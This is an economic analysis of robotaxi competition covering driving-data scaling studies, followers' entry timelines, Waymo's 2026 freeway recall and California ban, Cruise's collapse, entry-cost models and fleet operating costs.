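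In many products, a company learns most of what it needs from its first few users, so rivals catch up easily. Driving is different because a system must also handle edge cases, rare situations such as dust storms. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, note that a moderate amount of driving might make a system 90% accurate, while reaching 99% or 99.99% takes much more. Most of the economic value comes from those last gains, because nobody can safely remove the driver without them.

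Data are therefore probably most valuable just before a company removes its drivers. If a rival's software falls slightly short of the standard, the rival has no driverless service and the leader has the market to itself. Once the rival reaches the standard, the leader's extra data are worth much less.

### How the gains shrink

Many machine-learning systems improve along a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in data cuts their errors by the same percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that a robotaxi's failure rate depends on the amount of driving data like this:

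failures per million miles = 100 / √D

D is the data in millions of miles, and a failure is any event in which the car gets stuck and needs rescuing.

| Data (million miles) | Failures per million miles | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 32 | 68 |
| 100 | 10 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A leader with ten times as much data as its rival always has about a third as many failures, but as both companies collect more data, the difference shrinks from 68 failures per million miles to 2.2.

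Riders would hardly notice the difference at the bottom of the table. On five-mile trips, the rival's passengers would get stuck once in about 63,000 rides and the leader's once in 200,000. A city's fire department might notice, because if each company drove 4 million miles a week there, the rival would have about 13 stuck cars a week and the leader four.

Some failures may have causes that more data can't remove. If we add a constant of 2 to the formula to represent them, the rival in the last comparison has 5.2 failures per million miles and the leader has 3.0. The leader's rate is now more than half the rival's, so its proportional advantage also shrinks. How long a lead lasts depends a good deal on whether real driving systems have such a floor and how high it is.

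### What the scaling studies found

In the largest published study of this kind, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving. Given five seconds of a traffic scene, each model predicted how the road users in it would move over the next 11 seconds. Prediction error fell along a power law as training compute rose, but the curve fitted much better with a constant added. The team suspected that the constant came mainly from limits of the study, such as its simplified description of each scene, so it may not be a true ceiling on performance.

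The best use of extra computing power was to enlarge both the model and the dataset. For each tenfold increase in computing, the study's estimates imply a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. The driving models needed far more data for their size than language models do. One likely reason is that most driving is uneventful, so a typical hour on the road gives a model little new to learn from.

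A follower could fairly quickly collect as much data as the 5.6 million miles in the entire dataset, though the finding seems to favour whoever has the most miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far in about ten days in mid-2026, and Tesla's driverless cars would need ten weeks at their best pace. Ten ordinary days of driving would be less useful for training a model than the dataset, because Waymo had selected its recordings for variety.

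The recordings also came entirely from cars with human safety drivers, so while the study supports the claim that more driving data improves the software, it doesn't test whether *driverless* miles are especially useful. A company could have gathered similar recordings before carrying its first passenger.

A smaller experiment in the same study is encouraging for companies trying to catch up. Some models trained only on the movements of traffic around the recording car, yet could predict that car's own movements reasonably well. Ten miles of observing other vehicles were as useful as two to three miles of the recording car's own driving. All the data came from Waymo's sensors, so cheap dashcam video might be less useful.

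Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did a similar study at Nvidia. Their model turned camera images directly into a planned path for the next three seconds. They trained it on amounts of data that doubled from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, collected in more than ten countries, and estimated how much more it would need to improve further:

| Further reduction in error | Extra driving data needed |
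|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 hours |
| 3% | 29,000 hours |
| 5% | 273,000 hours |

These are extrapolations, and the team found its earlier ones too optimistic. The fitted curve also implies that unlimited data would cut the error by only about 7%.

A large fleet could collect even the largest of these amounts, 273,000 hours, quickly. At an average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's cars drive that long in about a week. Tesla's would take about seven weeks, so Tesla would reach a 5% improvement about six weeks later.

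Changing the model helped much more than adding data. With a larger image-processing network, the Nvidia team needed about 3,000 hours of data to match what a smaller network achieved with 8,192, or 63% less. A follower with better engineering can therefore make up for much of its missing data, at least until the leader adopts the same methods.

Researchers are also getting more out of each recording. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a model to predict how the scene will change as well as how to drive through it, so the model can learn from everything in the recording instead of only the driver's actions. According to its title, this approach amplifies the benefit of additional data. If so, it could help both leaders and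 followers, and perhaps leaders more.

### From better predictions to safer driving

Most of these measurements are open-loop, which means researchers compare a model's predictions with a recording of what a human driver did. The model's mistakes don't change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car. If it drifts towards the kerb, it has to recover from there, even though its training data may contain few examples of a car in that position.

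The Waymo and Nvidia studies differed on whether better predictions led to better simulated driving. In Waymo's study, the number of failed 30-second simulations fell steadily as computing power grew. In Nvidia's, the average distance between failures levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data, while the open-loop scores kept improving.

Several differences between the tests could explain this. Waymo's models received a clean description of the road and traffic, and they updated their plans ten times a second. Nvidia's models worked from camera images and were tested in only two highway scenarios. Waymo also counted a simulation as failed if the car made much more or much less progress than a human driver had, so a fall in its failures doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in crashes.

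*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that after open-loop training, one driving model hit pedestrians in 75% of simulated encounters, up from 36%. Further training in closed-loop simulation cut this to 12%. Another model in the study avoided collisions 97% of the time, but it braked unnecessarily in every case and made little progress.

None of these studies tested its models on public roads, so they can't show how much additional data improves real safety. The simulated results show that a model needs to learn from its own mistakes as well as copy recordings of good human drivers. An operator whose cars already drive themselves continually collects examples of those mistakes, which gives it an advantage over a company that has only recordings of people. But the pedestrian results came from simulation, so a follower can produce some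 of that experience without a fleet.

### How long did the followers take?

Waymo opened its robotaxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to Police1. The dates below are a crude measure of how long its lead lasted, because companies also had to wait for permits.

| Company | Start of service | Reach in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Phoenix, 2020 | 15 US cities |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Wuhan, August 2022 | 30 cities, including test sites |
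| Tesla | Austin, June 2025, with supervisors aboard | Eight cities in Texas and Florida |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, with paid rides from August 2026 | Two cities |

Baidu's two-year delay is especially informative because Baidu developed its system mostly on Chinese roads and had no access to Waymo's data. Pony.ai and WeRide have since built driverless services too. Zoox's software was ready earlier than its date suggests, because the company had to wait for federal permission to charge passengers.

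Later starters also seem to expand faster. Waymo took about five years to expand from one city to the five that CBS News listed in late 2025. Tesla went from one to eight in less than 18 months. Tesla could choose states with light rules, and some of its services are small. But cheaper sensors, better AI methods and Waymo's public example probably helped too.

Waymo has sped up too. It added ten cities in about a year, which brought its total to 15. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives that total for November. So Waymo's followers are reaching the point where it was a few years ago, while Waymo keeps advancing. The followers' level may be enough for riders in Austin, who need a car that can drive well there. The number of other cities its software can handle makes little difference to them.

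A list of successful followers leaves out the companies that failed. An analysis for the California State Assembly reports that 36 companies had permission to test self-driving cars with a human driver aboard, down from a high of 58. Six had received permission to test without one. Cruise had lost its permits for driverless testing and public service, and the analysis lists Waymo as the only company still holding a permit to deploy. California's record suggests that only a few rich, persistent companies can catch up.

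### Buying the software instead

If independent suppliers such as Wayve and Nvidia develop software that drives well enough to remove the human driver, a fleet owner could enter the market without repeating a decade of research. Software would then give no operator a lasting advantage.

A supplier with many customers can also collect data from far more miles of driving than any robotaxi fleet. If a million privately owned cars use its driver-assistance software and each drives 10,000 miles a year, together they cover 10 billion miles a year, about 50 times as many as Waymo's driverless cars at their mid-2026 pace. Tesla has the same advantage with its customers' cars, which began carrying eight cameras in late 2016.

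These cars have a human driver, though, who usually takes over before a mistake develops. The recordings show where the software needed help, but not whether it would have recovered by itself. Privately owned cars also spend much of their time on the same commutes. Fifty times as many miles therefore can't be 50 times as useful. Tesla still needed supervisors in its first robotaxis after more than eight years of collecting data.

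The carmakers may not hand over their data, either. Evans noted that some regarded it as their own because it came from their vehicles and customers. He doubted that this could last, since the company that makes the driving system needs the data to improve the system. A carmaker that shares its data helps its supplier build a better product, which the supplier can sell to other carmakers.

So far, the independent suppliers have not caught up with Waymo. The gap of a couple of years that Axios reported is serious for a company with little money, but short compared with the decade or more spent building the technology. If several suppliers close the gap, fleets will have to compete on other things, such as the cost of their cars.

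### Proving that a fleet is safe

A follower might write software as safe as the leader's and still be unable to prove it. In the United States, roughly one person dies in road crashes for every 100 million miles of driving. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has the same rate. The chance that it drives 300 million miles without a death is:

e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A company would therefore need about 300 million miles with no deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do better than average. At mid-2026 rates, Waymo drives that far in about 18 months. Tesla's driverless cars would take ten years at the pace of their best week, or about 15 months if their weekly mileage doubled every three months. Minor crashes are far more common, so a company can gather evidence about them much sooner.

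Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These are the company's own figures, and because they compare its cars with human drivers, they don't show that Waymo is safer than Zoox or Tesla. They probably still help Waymo win over nervous riders and officials in new cities, where a rival with a short record has less evidence of safety to offer.

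A long record also loses some of its value when the software changes, because miles driven by last year's version are only partial evidence about this year's. Miles on city streets are weak evidence of how the software will perform on freeways, where Waymo had trouble in 2026.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). Freeways matter commercially because they make long trips practical. Passengers could ride 45 miles from central San Francisco to San José's airport. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour on a freeway but 48 minutes at 25 miles an hour on ordinary streets, so a car that can't use freeways can make fewer than half as many of these trips in a day.

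*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice published by the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of its cars driving into construction zones. The first case was in Phoenix on 11 April, when a car drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cases followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. In some cases the software didn't recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

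*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo stopped freeway driving again the day after the Bay Area incidents and decided on a recall in June.

The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the fault. If one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, every other car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same place, whereas a human driver's mistake is individual. This helps to explain why five or seven cases could occur on a single day.

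Shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo started updating its cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June, without calling any into a garage. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Bay Area service followed at the end of July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The repair did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the company must show that its cars can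 safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It continued service on ordinary streets.

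Waymo, which has the most driverless miles in the country, failed to fix a known problem with construction zones in about five months. This is evidence against the idea that more miles automatically lead to better software. Rivals may have done worse, since few of them had driven as much on freeways with nobody aboard. But the episode shows that a lead on city streets doesn't fully carry over to new conditions, so a rival with better freeway software could take some of the long trips before Waymo returns to freeways.

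Waymo lost only part of its service, but Baidu lost all its paid rides in Wuhan for months. Cruise never recovered from losing its California permits. A city with one robotaxi operator can lose its whole driverless service overnight, which gives officials and booking apps a reason to want a second operator. The second is a useful backup only if its cars run different software, because fleets that license the same driving system could all be off the road on the same day.

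## How much money does entry take, and how many firms can the market pay for?

Some companies have spent more than $10 billion developing a driving system, and a company that gives up recovers little of that money. The cars cost much less in total, and other investors can pay for them. On rough assumptions, what Americans already spend on ride-hailing could repay the development costs of three to five companies. A larger market could support more, unless the leaders respond by spending ever more on better software. Argo AI and Cruise, the best-known failures, both had backers that could have afforded to continue.

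### Money a company can't get back

Strictly speaking, only sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it quits, deter entry. Suppose a newcomer buys 1,000 cars for $100 million and could sell them a year later for $80 million. If the leader slashes fares and the newcomer has to quit then, the newcomer loses only $20 million on the cars. If it spent the $100 million on software that nobody wants to buy, it loses the full amount. So it won't write the software unless it expects fares to stay well above running costs after it enters. It can't count on this, because the leader has already paid for its own software and will keep operating at any fare that covers its running costs.

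| Spending | Rough size | If the firm leaves one city | If it leaves the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the software | Over $10 billion for some firms | Still useful elsewhere | Mostly lost |
| Launching in a US city | $15–30 million | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Cars | About $100,000 each for Waymo's newest | Can move to another city | Partly lost |
| Depots | Varies | Partly lost | Partly lost |

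The consultancy BCG estimated the figures for software and city launches. It attributes most of the launch cost to software, connectivity and mapping, which can't be used elsewhere, and expects that cost to halve over the next decade. Early losses are also sunk, since a company that carries passengers below cost for three years can't get that money back.

How much of a car's price is sunk depends on who else might buy it. Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, is an electric van from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) cites Forbes estimates that the van is worth about $38,000 and Waymo's equipment another $25,000. The tariff adds about $48,000, for a total of roughly $111,000. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) gives a tariff of 102.5%, which would make the total about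 $103,000.

Ordinary American drivers can't buy these vans, and a buyer abroad wouldn't pay extra to cover an American tariff. If Waymo closed and no other American operator wanted the vans, it would probably lose at least the tariff, which is about two-fifths of the price. Zoox's cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals, would be even harder to sell.

### A simple model of entry

Suppose N identical companies each decide how many rides to offer, as robotaxi operators in effect do when they order cars. The more rides they offer between them, the lower the fare. We can choose units so that the highest profit margin any rider would pay is 1, and let S be the number of rides people would take if fares only covered running costs. With a straight-line demand curve:

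margin = 1 − total rides / S

Each company picks the number of rides that maximises its profit, given what the others offer. All of them then offer S/(N+1) rides at a margin of 1/(N+1), so each earns:

profit = S / (N+1)²

New companies keep arriving until this profit only just covers the sunk cost of entry, F. Setting the two equal gives:

N = √(S/F) − 1

If S/F is 16, the market has room for three firms, and a market four times as large has room for seven. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each new firm also pushes down the margin.

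Americans spend roughly $50 billion a year on ride-hailing, according to The Economist. As an illustration, if a monopolist could keep a fifth of that as profit before entry costs, and investors wanted a 10% annual return, the monopoly would be worth $100 billion. A single firm earns S/4 in the formula, so S is $400 billion.

| Entry cost per firm | Firms at current spending | Firms in a market four times as large |
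|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | 11 |
| $25 billion | 3 | 7 |
| $100 billion | 1 | 3 |

These numbers depend on how hard the firms compete. If two operators with spare cars always undercut each other until fares only covered running costs, neither could recover what it spent on software, so a second company would stay out no matter how large the market became.

The same formula works for a single city, where F is the cost of launching there. If launching costs $20 million, a city that spends $40 million a year on hired rides has room for three operators that already own their software. At $20 a ride, $40 million a year pays for about 5,500 rides a day. In a city that small, splitting riders between fleets would limit the number of operators more than launch costs would. Launch costs are therefore a small obstacle in most large cities once a company has working software.

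BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars, probably spread over 10 to 15 cities, to cover its operating costs. No American operator is close to that yet. BCG's central forecast is about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035, enough for 17 operators with 20,000 cars each. If the forecast is roughly right, this threshold would limit the number of firms much more in the next few years than in the long run.

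### Why a larger market may not have more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that the number of firms may stop growing as a market expands if companies can spend money to improve their product. Suppose better software makes a ride worth $1 more to passengers. The improvement brings in up to $1 million in a market of a million rides, and up to $1 billion in a market of a billion. Companies therefore spend more on quality as the market grows, so F rises along with S. If F rose from $25 billion to $100 billion while the market quadrupled, the table above would give three firms both before and after.

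Sutton's model shows what the number of firms then depends on. Let β be the percentage by which a company must raise its spending to make riders willing to pay 1% more. The model uses a different demand curve, under which each of N equal firms earns S/N². If one firm improves its quality by 1%, its profit rises by 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³ and its costs rise by 1% of βF. Firms stop improving when the gain equals the cost:

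2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF

Firms also stop entering when F = S/N². Substituting this for F gives:

2(N − 1)²/N = β

S has cancelled out, so a larger market has no more firms than a smaller one. The market has room for two firms if β is 1, three if it is about 2.7, and five if it is 6.4. When quality is cheap to improve, β is low, and firms spend so much trying to outdo each other that only a few can recover what they spent.

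Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In products such as salt and sugar, where advertising does little, larger markets could have many small firms. In heavily advertised products, such as breakfast cereals, a few firms stayed dominant even in large markets. Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), extends the argument to research, with an exception for industries whose customers need different technologies. These industries can spend heavily on research and still have many firms, because a leader in one technology gains little from customers who need another.

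### What the companies have raised

Waymo's published funding is by far the largest. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion in a share sale that valued the company at $126 billion, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that analysts had valued it at about $30 billion five years earlier. The announcement names more than a dozen outside investors, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) says Alphabet was expected to supply $13 billion. If so, outsiders provided less than a fifth of the money. An independent start-up with the same technology might have struggled to raise as much.

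In October, Waymo borrowed for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan led by the investment firms Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. Octus, a credit news service, had earlier reported that Waymo wanted $2–3 billion. One of its sources said that even a loan of that size would be among the largest ever to a company losing money before interest, tax and depreciation. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark.

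That margin costs $5,250 a year on a $100,000 car, or about 80 cents a ride at Waymo's average of roughly 18 rides per car per day. A weaker rival that had to pay twice the margin would spend another 80 cents a ride. That handicap is less than half the $1.90 a ride that a fleet with a quarter of the leader's rides loses in the earlier density example.

The loan is meant to help pay for Waymo's planned growth from about 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo has not confirmed the plan, which Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) attributes to Semafor's unnamed sources. Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts the cost of each Ojai at $98,000 to $115,000. At those prices, 16,000 more cars would cost between $1.6 billion and $1.8 billion, which is about a third of the loan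 and far less than the cost of developing the software. At the $200,000 or more that Carscoops gives for each of Waymo's older Jaguars, the same expansion would have cost at least $3.2 billion.

Amazon and Tesla don't publish comparable figures. Amazon reportedly paid about $1.2 billion for Zoox in 2020 and doesn't report Zoox's spending separately. A lack of money is clearly not what keeps Zoox small. Zoox had only 105 robotaxis when it recalled its whole fleet in the summer of 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Zoox published its safety maths weeks after a fleet recall*), and it was still waiting for permission to charge passengers.

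Tesla has spent billions of dollars training its AI systems on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Economist. The same work improves the driver-assistance software in the cars it sells, so its car buyers in effect pay part of the cost of entering the robotaxi market. Waymo has to recover its own entry cost from rides alone, unless it licenses its software.

The Chinese companies have entered with much less money. Pony.ai and WeRide raised about $860 million and $310 million when they listed in Hong Kong in November 2025. The total is around 7% of Waymo's 2026 share sale, although both companies had already listed in New York and had raised money before. They now have about 5,000 robotaxis between them. Their example suggests that $10 billion is closer to the cost of going first in an expensive country than to the cost of entry everywhere. It doesn't show that an American start-up could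 enter for $1 billion, because engineers and cars cost less in China.

Investors value Waymo at $126 billion, more than the $100 billion that a permanent monopoly of current American ride-hailing would be worth in the example above. Unless they expect much higher margins, they must be counting on a bigger market, either from cheaper rides or from other countries. A bigger market would also have room for more competitors, unless Sutton's argument applies.

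### Is driving a race to spend more?

Until a company can remove its drivers, even small improvements are worth heavy spending, so robotaxis fit Sutton's argument well up to that point. One of Waymo's new investors, Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia, credits it with a "compounding data advantage", which implies that companies keep competing to improve after they remove their drivers.

The evidence for this is weaker. Once cars rarely get stuck, riders will hardly notice further improvements. If riders won't pay for those improvements, β becomes very large and companies have no reason to keep raising their spending. F then stops growing with the market, and the simple model applies again.

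Riders also seem to want improvements that a company can make by buying more cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robotaxi on the Road*, surveyed 462 people in four Chinese cities for BCG. Of the 210 who were new to robotaxis, over 60% said wider coverage and better service efficiency, such as speed, would make them ride more often. The researchers waited an average of 11 minutes for their own test rides. A company can shorten that wait by adding cars, which it can move or sell later, so competing this way raises sunk costs much less than research does. Wider coverage, however, also requires some new mapping and testing.

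The same team took 79 rides with four operators in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Only five rides had a safety driver aboard, and the team suspected a human takeover on only three rides. The sample is too small to compare safety, but it suggests that several companies can build software good enough for passengers.

Robotaxis therefore seem closer to a market with a very large but roughly fixed entry cost than to one where that cost keeps rising. But better software can still win trips in some conditions, such as on freeways, in snow and in construction zones. If the cars come to seem alike, operators may also start spending heavily on advertising, which is how the food companies in Sutton's study kept their markets concentrated.

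### Argo AI and Cruise

Argo AI was a start-up founded in Pittsburgh in 2016. Ford promised it $1 billion over five years, and Volkswagen joined in 2020 with $1 billion in cash and a self-driving subsidiary that Volkswagen valued at $1.6 billion. By 2022, Argo was testing cars in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel and offering rides there through Lyft with safety drivers. But it couldn't find new investors. In October 2022, Ford wrote off $2.7 billion of its investment and Argo closed.

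Ford still had money when Argo ran out, but it moved its spending to systems that assist a human driver. It thought profitable driverless cars were still a long way off and that it wouldn't necessarily have to build the technology itself. Some of the investment survived, since Ford hired several hundred of Argo's staff to work on driver assistance. If investors require a 10% annual return, delaying all future profits by five years cuts their present value by 38%. In the earlier example with a $25 billion entry cost, that would reduce the number of firms from three to two.

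General Motors bought Cruise in 2016. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this account of what it had shown.

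Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and then recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The Economist judges that the accident threatened the company's existence because Cruise was not fully open about it.

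General Motors kept funding Cruise for another year while Cruise returned to testing with safety drivers. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion by then. It couldn't recover that money by closing the service, so continuing made sense only if future profits would justify the spending still to come. General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by stopping.

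General Motors could have afforded to keep funding Cruise. In November 2023, about five weeks after Cruise lost its permits, General Motors announced a $10 billion buyback of its own shares. The crash and Cruise's handling of it had set Cruise back, since it had to regain its permits and the public's trust while Waymo was signing up riders. Cruise might well have lasted longer if it had kept its permits, although General Motors could still have lost patience with the losses.

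Both cases show that a developer with one or two main backers depends on their patience as well as their wealth, and neither supports the claim that only the richest companies can survive. Waymo also depends heavily on Alphabet's patience and wealth, but its new lenders and shareholders give it somewhat more protection.

### Who else can pay for the cars?

An investment fund could buy the cars and take a share of each fare, leaving the developer to pay only for the software and the launch. Suppose the fund wants a 10% return on a $100,000 car that lasts five years and makes 18 trips a day. If the car is worthless at the end, the fund needs about $4.00 a ride. If it can sell the car for half the original price, it needs about $2.80.

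A robotaxi's resale value depends on its developer, because a car that works with only one company's software may be worth little if that company closes or loses its permits, as Cruise did. So investors will probably charge a small developer more to finance its cars than they charge Waymo. They might charge less for ordinary cars with removable equipment, because other people could drive them.

Uber is another possible buyer. It has agreed with the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro to introduce 20,000 robotaxis over six years, according to The Economist. At $100,000 each, the cars would cost $2 billion, or about $330 million a year. Uber generated $6.9 billion of free cash flow in 2024, so it could easily pay for them itself or with partners. Nuro could then reach national scale without buying a fleet, but it would still have to finish the software.

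Tesla could expand its fleet with cars that customers have already bought. Musk has promised since 2019 that owners will be able to put their cars into Tesla's robotaxi service when they aren't using them. If the owners of two million Teslas could do this and one in a hundred agreed, Tesla would gain 20,000 cars, as many as Waymo hopes to have at the end of 2027. But Tesla would have to share the fares with the owners, and many of them would need their cars during rush hour, when riders need them too. The cars would also be spread across the areas where owners live, which could leave few in the busiest districts.

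Cheaper vehicles would reduce the capital a firm needs to enter. Baidu says its car costs at most $30,000 to manufacture. At that cost, a fleet of 20,000 would take $600 million, compared with about $2.2 billion for 20,000 Ojais. A 127.5% tariff would raise the price of Baidu's car in the United States to about $68,000. The American ban on importing Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software, which Herger mentions, is a bigger obstacle.

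Waymo partly gets around these rules by importing Zeekr's vans and fitting its own driving system. It planned to import 5,100 of them by the end of 2026. Hyundai, a supplier outside China, also plans to build "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo, according to Stumpf. A small American developer can't offer a carmaker orders of that size, so it may have to pay more per car. In the Gulf, where Chinese operators already run their own cars, a newcomer with good software can buy a cheap Chinese vehicle without paying the American tariff.

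## Which costs of running a fleet fall with size, and at what scale?

A fleet seems to get most of the savings from size once it is large enough for one busy depot or one dense city. The cost of remote assistance per ride keeps falling as a fleet grows across a whole country, but that cost is probably small. California's data don't show steady gains from size. Waymo's fleet there kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, yet the share of its miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. A small rival can also rent depots and hire cleaning crews from contractors, and leave the busiest hours to human drivers on a booking app.

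### A robotaxi's day

A robotaxi waits for requests, drives to pickups, carries passengers and returns to a depot for charging, cleaning and repairs. The entries in the table are rough judgements because operators don't publish their costs for each task.

| Task | What the cost mainly depends on | Where a larger fleet saves money |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting and repositioning | Idle time and empty miles | Within a city, if cars and riders become denser |
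| Driving to pickups | Distance to the rider | Within a city |
| Carrying passengers | Miles | Hardly anywhere |
| Charging | Electricity, depot space and distance to the depot | Up to one full depot, then a little within a city |
| Cleaning | Rides | Hardly anywhere, once a crew is busy |
| Repairs | Miles | Within a depot for labour, across a country for parts |
| Remote assistance | Miles | Across a country |

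The drive to each passenger gets shorter as there are more idle cars per square mile, but the ride itself uses about the same electricity and tire rubber per mile in a fleet of 100 cars as in one of 10,000.

Depot costs per car fall sharply as a fleet fills its first depot. If a site with room for 200 cars costs $2 million a year in rent, equipment and staff, the cost per car is $40,000 with 50 cars and $10,000 with 200. The next car needs a second depot, so the cost per car doesn't fall any further.

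Using several depots does shorten the trips to them. A car that drives 60,000 miles a year covers about 164 miles a day. If it visits a depot five miles away twice a day, it drives 20 of those miles getting there and back. Replacing that depot with four spread over the same area would roughly halve the distance, saving about 10 miles a day, or 6% of the car's driving. An operator would need about 800 cars to fill four depots.

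Cleaning is manual work, so its cost per ride would be much the same for a fleet of any size. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) notes that no driver is present to deter passengers from making a mess. If a worker on $30 an hour spends ten minutes a day on each car, cleaning costs about 28 cents a ride at Waymo's average of 18 rides per car per day.

### Remote assistance and the San Francisco blackout

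According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars in California had 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026. That was 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to about 4 because mileage grew while rides fell.

The need for help therefore grew in line with miles, but the number of staff can grow more slowly. A remote centre needs spare workers for when several cars need help at once, and random swings in demand are smaller relative to the average in a large fleet. Suppose each stop takes ten minutes of a worker's time, and the centre keeps spare workers equal to twice the square root of the average number busy. California's stops would keep about 12 people busy on average, so the centre would need about 19 on duty. A rival with a quarter of the rides would need six or seven, which is over a third more workers per ride.

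At $40 an hour, that comes to about 42 cents a ride for the leader and 57 cents for the rival. The true cost is higher if workers also answer many shorter requests, but the 15-cent gap is small compared with the $1.90 that a fleet of this relative size loses through lower density in the earlier example.

This saving disappears when every car needs help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and that some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m.

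Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes during which a car can't proceed without outside help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo can now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask for help less often. But with ten times as many cars on the same streets that evening, it would have needed roughly ten times as many people to help them.

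### Why did Waymo's empty miles rise?

Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Judging from the figures, about 85% of the extra miles were empty. Miles with no ride assigned rose by 50%.

Hubbard suggests several explanations but says the data can't show which is right. Waymo may have added cars faster than demand required. Its rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% fewer than in June. Or its cars may have been driving in new areas to prepare for opening service there, which adds miles without adding rides. The area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18.

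Hubbard also suggests that cars were badly spread out while Waymo recovered from its freeway suspension. This explanation seems weaker, because the suspension covered about six weeks of the second quarter and only about four of the third, although freeway service came back gradually.

It matters which explanation is right because preparing new areas is a temporary cost of growth, while a surplus of cars would last until Waymo attracted more riders or slowed its purchases. Rides recovered in September, so any surplus may already have been shrinking.

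Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyses the 86 million miles that Waymo reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025. In the first month, cars had a passenger aboard for only 36% of their miles. That share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025.

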